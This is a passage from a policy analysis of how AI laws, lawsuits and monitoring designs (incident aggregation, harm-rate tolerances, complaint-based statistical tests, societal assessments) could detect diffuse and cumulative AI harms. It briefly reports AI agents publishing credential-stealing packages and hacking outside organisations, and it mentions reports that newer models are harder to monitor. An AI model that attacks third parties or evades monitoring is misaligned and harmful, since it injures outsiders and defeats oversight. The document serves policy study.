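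Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents, including any that "directly or indirectly" lead to the death of, or serious harm to the health of, even one person. With a threshold of one, the EU could in principle receive a report of every wrong dose that seriously injured someone and count the cases.

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, which are complete products, but Article 55 applies the term to the models inside them. Bastians and Herbosch warn that developers may use the resulting uncertainty to report less. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software package registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident.

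*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act creates a similar reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), these reports should help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns" early. That aim suits diffuse harms, but the reports may not arrive for some time. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Gao, Yicai, 2026). National authorities will receive the reports, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

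### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers of advanced models can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and OpenAI has signed it. According to CSET, developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble SB 53's list. The main addition is manipulation, which could cover some harm that builds up over many conversations.

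Developers must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the types they should consider, including risks to public health and societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes. These categories are broad enough to include gradual disempowerment. But the developer decides whether its model poses such a risk, and if it concludes that the model doesn't, it has nothing further to assess.

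The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that the Code's rules for incidents require companies to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and other companies report problems to them. Companies' incident reports must analyse the root cause, which could help officials notice when several incidents share one. After the first report, a company must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved. That schedule suits a break-in, but harm from everyday use might never be resolved.

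### The Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), comes closer to treating harm as an ongoing condition. Article 34 requires the largest online services to assess systemic risks from their design, operation and use, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

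On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027. It must assess risks including harm to minors, to users' physical and mental well-being and to elections. These risks cover much of what OpenAI measured voluntarily in 2025.

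The DSA designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but that most people's experience of ChatGPT is ordinary conversation, which may not involve a search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess too. If regulators or courts disagreed, the law might cover a search for news but not months of conversation with someone in crisis.

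Approved researchers will also be able to check some of OpenAI's claims, because Article 40 lets them request data to study systemic risks and judge whether a company's measures are adequate. The public may have to wait longer for ChatGPT's risk assessment. The first services were designated in April 2023 and their assessments appeared in November 2024. With a similar delay, ChatGPT's would appear in 2028.

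### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship and meet a person's social needs. Their operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as by referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

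From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. This duty doesn't depend on an incident or a minimum number of victims, so the office will receive a regular count of one possible sign of diffuse harm.

The count will be hard to interpret. If a company's referrals rose from 20,000 to 40,000, its users might be in greater distress, it might have twice as many users, or its software might have become better at recognising a crisis. The law doesn't require companies to report their user numbers with the count. The law also excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, and it may be unclear whether a general assistant like ChatGPT counts as a companion.

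People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This partly addresses Kolt's point about small losses, since a person whose loss is only $50 still has a reason to sue.

### What lawsuits can do

Negligence and product liability claims don't require a minimum number of victims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide proceed with claims against Character.AI, and treated the company's app as a product for some of those claims. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

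A lawsuit can expose a hazard after one injury, but usually only if the victim can prove the cause. In the earlier example modelled on Vioxx, 1,180 patients had heart attacks, and the drug had about a 15% chance of having caused each one. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so if all 1,180 patients sued with no other evidence, they would all lose. If courts instead awarded each patient 15% of the cost of a heart attack, the company would pay for 180 heart attacks, which is the number it caused. Courts seldom do this, although settlements can have a similar effect.

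Market-share liability solves a different problem, that of victims who can't prove which company's product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years the women often couldn't prove whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, unless the manufacturer could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question.

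People hurt by a chatbot usually know which one they used but can't prove that it caused the harm, and market-share liability doesn't help them prove it. The rule could be more useful to someone hurt by false information online who can't tell which model wrote it. But DES manufacturers all used the same formula, whereas chatbots differ in safety, so dividing damages by market share could make a careful company pay for a careless one's mistakes. The comparison with DES would be fairer if the models shared a flaw, as they might in an algorithmic monoculture.

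Software updates complicate lawsuits further. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* notes that strict liability, which holds even careful manufacturers responsible for defects, gives limited guidance when a product keeps changing after its sale. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier. For products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and sometimes lets courts presume causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

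### Where gaps remain

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) shows that AI regulation consists of many separate laws. It sorts policies by the harm they address, such as misinformation, bias, loss of privacy and inequality from automation. The table below compares only the laws discussed here.

| Law | Diffuse harm | Correlated failure | Cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: risk assessment | If specific to the most advanced capabilities | On the same condition | Manipulation, and other risks the developer identifies |
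| EU AI Act: incident reports | Individual deaths and serious injuries, though the scope for models is uncertain | A root cause may reveal a link | Usually only after serious harm |
| Digital Services Act | Well-being, minors and other listed risks | Within one large service | Effects on elections and public debate |
| SB 243 | Suicidal crises among users of companion chatbots | No | Break reminders for minors |
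| Injury lawsuits | If a victim can prove the cause | After the harm, if victims can prove a shared defect | Rarely |

These laws therefore cover diffuse harm best, especially in the EU. A chatbot that advises doctors on dosing might still fall outside several of them if its mistakes weren't specific to advanced models, it had too few users for the DSA, and it wasn't a companion chatbot.

The laws in the table cover correlated failure mostly within a single company. None of them requires anyone to find out whether models from different developers share a flaw, although reports to a common regulator could reveal one after people have been hurt. The laws cover gradual disempowerment even less. The DSA and the Code can apply to some of its effects on democracy, but neither requires anyone to assess how many decisions governments and employers have handed to AI in total.

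The EU has only just begun to enforce its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

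The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

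The Act covers risks to society as a whole, but its best-known investigation so far concerns break-ins, which have dates and victims. This gives some support to narrow thresholds, though it may only reflect what happened in the law's first months of enforcement. The DSA provides a counterexample. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread of sexualised images. It didn't have to decide whether thousands of images an hour were one incident or many.

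## What could a rule count instead of single incidents?

A rule could count groups of incidents that share a cause, changes in the rate of a harm, patterns in public complaints, or signs of how much a society depends on AI. SB 53 counts none of these. Each would cover some harms that a single-incident threshold misses, but each needs different data and gives different people a reason to distort that data.

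### Incidents with a shared cause

The smallest change to SB 53 would be an aggregation rule, which might take only one sentence:

> Incidents that occur within any period of 12 months and have the same apparent root cause are a single incident, whether they involve one frontier model or several.

The "apparent root cause" comes from the EU's rule for banks, but the period is twice as long as that rule's six months.

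The sentence would settle the earlier example of an AI agent that steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year. If one faulty update caused all the thefts and they were spread evenly, the agent would take $100 million a month. As SB 53 stands, the developer could argue that these were 600,000 small incidents. With the new sentence, the total would pass a billion dollars in the eleventh month, and the developer would have 15 days to report it. If the period were six months, the total would never exceed $600 million, which is below the threshold.

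A report in the eleventh month would come too late for half a million victims. The sentence could do more good before a model's release, because the same definition determines which risks large developers must assess. They would have to consider whether a model could steal small amounts from many people, as well as large amounts at once.

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk twice, once for developers' duties and once for whistleblowers, so it would have to add the sentence in both places. SB 53 also overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a wider definition would block more of these local rules.

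Someone would still have to notice that the incidents are related. A developer can search its logs for a common fault but may not know who was harmed. The victims' banks can see that money is missing, but they can't see which model was involved. California's Office of Emergency Services would also struggle to connect the incidents, because developers only have to report those that already qualify. Outside researchers would have even less information, since SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The aggregation rule would therefore need a companion rule requiring developers to submit brief records of much smaller incidents.

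Developers could avoid having incidents added together by describing their causes narrowly. A company that altered its agent slightly each month could blame each month's thefts on a different version. Because of the word "apparent", the state would not have to prove the cause, but officials could abuse this by describing causes too broadly. They could attribute all of a model's mistakes to the company's decision to release it. Gomez and colleagues sort root causes into technical, capability and contextual ones, each with its own time window, which might limit such arguments. They acknowledge that matching incidents across companies would be difficult.

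An aggregation rule suits correlated failure best. Even if legislators added wrong doses to SB 53's list of conduct, the company could say that 500 unrelated errors each had a different cause. Cumulative harm may take much longer than a year to build up, and many of its steps are not incidents.

### Changes in a rate of harm

Some harms never stop, so a rule could instead set a tolerance, a level of ongoing harm above which someone must report or act. Gomez and colleagues take the idea partly from the Bank of England, which requires financial firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruptions become intolerable. For example, a bank might decide that its customers can manage without its payment service for one day but not for two.

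A disruption has a beginning and an end, however, so the monitoring of fraud losses mentioned earlier is a closer model for standing conditions.

Gomez and colleagues propose three steps for AI. Developers would first agree on standard categories of harm, then monitor them continuously. Limits would be set last. The order matters because without shared categories, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline. Banks faced the same problem with losses from errors, fraud and system failures. They could monitor these losses against tolerances only after they had agreed how to classify them. A reportable event might be a sudden spike, a sustained increase over a set period, or a rise above a fixed limit.

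OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania can illustrate how much data this would take. If the rate rose to 0.08% of 800 million users, the number of people affected would rise from 560,000 to 640,000. An auditor who examined a random sample of 100,000 users would expect to find about 70 cases before the rise and 80 after it. But chance alone typically moves such a count by about 8 (one standard error), so the auditor couldn't reliably distinguish an increase of 10 from chance variation.

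In a sample of one million, the expected count would rise from 700 to 800. Chance would typically move the count by about 26, so the rise would be about 3.8 standard errors and very unlikely to be luck.

Suppose the auditor checks every week and raises an alarm at three standard errors above the usual count. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a decade. After a rise to 0.08%, the larger sample would trigger the alarm in about three weeks out of four, and the smaller one in fewer than one week in twenty. These figures assume that the auditor knows the old rate exactly. If the auditor had instead estimated that rate, 0.07%, from a sample of one million, the rise would be only about 2.6 standard errors.

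A larger sample wouldn't correct errors in the measurement itself. If OpenAI updated the software that flags conversations, and the new version wrongly flagged one more user in 10,000, the measured rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.08% even though nobody was worse off. To prevent this, a company could run the old and new versions side by side after each update.

A weekly rate also doesn't show how long people's problems last. If 0.07% of users showed signs of crisis every week for a year, they could be the same 560,000 people throughout or 29 million different people. Li and colleagues recommend tracking changes across repeated interactions, which would help tell these cases apart.

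Developers can search all the conversations they hold, so they don't need a sample. A regulator would need one to check a company's figures, but giving officials access to a million people's conversations would raise serious privacy problems.

A developer that controls the data can also stay within a tolerance without helping anyone. If each year's limit were 10% above the previous year's rate, the rate could double in eight years without exceeding the limit. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If ChatGPT gained 400 million users and none of them showed signs of crisis, the rate would fall below 0.05% while the number of people in crisis stayed the same, so a rule should limit both the number and the rate. A company could also train its chatbot to change the subject when someone mentioned hearing voices. The recorded signs of psychosis would then fall even if no fewer users had psychosis.

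Tolerances work best for diffuse harm. They could also reveal a correlated failure once it began to hurt people, but unlike a bank's capital buffer, they wouldn't prepare anyone for a failure that hadn't happened yet. They could cover cumulative harm only if it had a measurable sign.

### Complaints from the public

Regulators would depend less on developers if they collected reports from people who think an AI system has harmed them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting such reports about particular AI systems and looking for patterns across them. The proposal is modeled partly on VAERS, the U.S. system for reporting health problems after vaccination. A single report rarely proves that a vaccine caused the problem, but officials can investigate if one problem is reported unusually often after one vaccine.

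The difficulty is deciding when there are enough reports to act on. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for this. The analyst chooses a factor, β, and the test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the product's users.

If an analyst runs an ordinary statistical test after every new report and stops at the first significant result, they will raise far too many false alarms. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the analyst looks. One version works like a series of bets that a group is over-represented.

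Suppose young men received 10% of vaccine doses and the analyst sets β at 2. The assumption is then that they account for at most 20% of reports. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1. Each report from a young man multiplies it by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from young men, the average multiplier is:

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

The bet is then fair, so the analyst gains nothing on average. But if half of the reports come from young men, the analyst's money grows by about 12% per report and typically passes $290 after about 50 reports.

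The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. If the analyst tests 29 groups and raises an alarm for any group whose bet reaches $290, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. Dai and colleagues used the same number of groups and the same 10% limit in their first experiment, although their test also adjusts the size of the bets as reports arrive.

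For that experiment, they replayed the reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, that VAERS received after COVID-19 vaccinations. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published analyses did not confirm the risk to young men until later. But Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look for, though they suggest that doctors' early case reports could have alerted an analyst at the time.

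Their second experiment used 183,000 mortgage applicants whom three of the largest U.S. lenders had turned down in 2019. The applicants had not filed complaints in a shared database, so the researchers simulated the complaints and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who was most likely to complain. In the groups it flagged first, lenders had refused applicants with healthy debt levels at 1.65 to 1.7 times the average rate. With β at 1.8, the test needed about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

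An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among the complaints by a factor of at least β, and some groups may complain more readily than others. If a group files at most b times as many complaints as average for the same amount of harm, its risk is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the minimum is 1.4 times the average. But if an online campaign raised b to 2, the minimum would fall to 0.875 times the average, and the alarm would no longer show that the group was suffering more harm than average.

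Dai and colleagues simulated a similar problem by making the applicants with the worst finances the most likely to complain. At one setting, a faster but less cautious version of the test then flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal. Companies could instead delay an alarm by making the complaint form hard to find.

Because the test compares groups, it would miss a chatbot that harmed everyone equally. It could still be useful for comparing the users of different models. If one model answered 30% of patients' questions about medicines but accounted for 75% of complaints about wrong doses, the test would flag it even if the complaints came from a thousand hospitals. Dai and colleagues let an analyst define groups by any recorded feature, although their experiments used only demographic ones. Each complaint would have to name the model, and the analyst would need to know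 how many patients used each one.

The power to act on complaints depends on who collects them. A developer can match complaints to its software changes and withdraw a faulty version, but it can also ignore complaints or keep them secret. A hospital can change how its staff use a product. A government agency or nonprofit is more independent but may know little beyond what the complaints contain, and nonprofit projects often run out of money. SB 53 requires frontier developers to give people a way to contact them, but not to count the messages or look for patterns.

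Public posts can supply some of the missing information. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to the study, researchers could have noticed the growing use of ChatGPT for emotional support almost as it happened. But the posts can't show how common such use was or whether the release caused the increase.

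Complaints are least likely to reveal cumulative harm to culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes what people want, so if AI slowly changed a culture, people might come to want different things and feel no loss to report.

### The state of society as a whole

If a harm involves no incidents and prompts no complaints, governments could still look for it by assessing society as a whole every year or two. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess how well a country could withstand risks from AI. They group indicators into three kinds:

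- **Vulnerability:** conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity:** the ability to respond to a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines.
- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity workers.

A trial on Australia using public data found possible weaknesses in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce. It could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined how resilient a country ought to be. Many of the sources were international rankings, in which a country can rise just because others get worse. Up-to-date figures were also hard to find.

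The framework so far covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI but thought the definitions were not ready. They suggest that later versions could cover emotional dependence, loss of skills and AI failures in financial markets. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to AI agents and measures what individual companies add to a society's resilience.

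Several other proposals try to measure influence directly, rather than resilience. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many people belong to "decisive coalitions". In voting theory, these are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a decision, and there are ten ways to choose three. If AI systems replace the members one at a time, the number of all-human groups of three falls from ten to four, then to one, then to none. After the third replacement, people can no longer win a vote without the support of at least one AI system, even though nothing dramatic happens when that member is replaced.

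Other proposals focus on individual decisions. *AI for Human Agency*, an online research agenda, separates three kinds of loss: people can't follow how others reach decisions, can't decide without AI, or make decisions that no longer affect anything. It suggests giving more weight to the most consequential decisions, so AI's influence on a central bank's interest rate would count more than its influence on a lunch menu. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I started with a workplace question*, proposes tracking how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep over them. The author sees people's growing dependence on AI for thinking as a possible early warning.

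Some of the data already exist. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points to trading records, government purchasing databases and company filings as baselines for measuring changes caused by AI. It suggests the main obstacle is that nobody is searching these records for such changes.

How much people use AI is a poor measure of how much it disempowers them. According to a LessWrong post, *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, many proposed indicators don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if AI writes all of a company's code, its programmers may have lost nothing important, and many people would see this as progress.

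A count of decisions that people formally approve could also mislead. A ministry could appear independent of AI by having an official sign every decision. An official who signed 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have an average of 72 seconds for each. An assessor could test whether this review was meaningful by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the official rejected.

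Dependence on a few models is easier to measure. Suppose 60% of a state's hospitals use one model, and 20% use each of two others. The squares of these shares add up to 0.44, and 1 divided by 0.44 is about 2.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 2.3 equal suppliers. The assessor should also test whether the three models make the same mistakes. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and a state could require the same of its hospitals.

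Periodic assessment is the only one of the four designs that could cover most of gradual disempowerment. It could also reveal the conditions for a correlated failure before anyone was hurt. But it would provide little information about how many people were suffering diffuse harm. A government would also be assessing its own dependence on AI, so it would have a reason to choose flattering indicators.

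### What happens after an alarm

Detecting a trend does not guarantee a remedy. In 2021 Mozilla used reports from volunteers to show that YouTube's recommendation system was disproportionately responsible for videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but, as Dai, Raji and colleagues note, never disclosed whether the study had led it to change the system.

A regulator with good data could be just as powerless. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. But the Act doesn't expressly let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to repair or withdraw a model, or set a tolerance. Each design would need additional powers:

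| What the rule counts | Who holds the data | What it covers best | Power the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with a shared cause | Developers and the businesses that use their models | Correlated failure | To compare companies' records and order a developer to fix a shared fault |
| Changes in a rate of harm | Developers | Diffuse harm | To audit the figures and require action above a limit |
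| Complaints from the public | Whoever runs the complaint system | Harm concentrated in one group or model | To obtain user numbers and make the developer investigate |
| The state of society | Governments, employers and hospitals | Cumulative harm and shared dependence | To limit which decisions institutions hand to AI |

Harm caused by a single update is the simplest to remedy, because the developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If signs of distress rise slowly for no clear reason, withdrawing the chatbot might remove a source of support for some of the people the regulator wants to protect. The regulator could instead require the company to release its next changes to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, and compare the groups to see which changes increased distress. A pollution cap is easier to enforce because officials can usually estimate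 how much each source contributes.

For gradual disempowerment, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to return decisions to people, and test whether they could do so. A ministry could have its staff work without AI for one week each year. If they couldn't do their work, the ministry could train more people or take back some decisions from AI before the remaining experts retired.

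Keeping enough trained staff would cost money even in years when nobody needed them, and a company that kept them could lose business to rivals that didn't. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company in a market to keep enough trained staff, but competitors abroad would not have to follow the rule.
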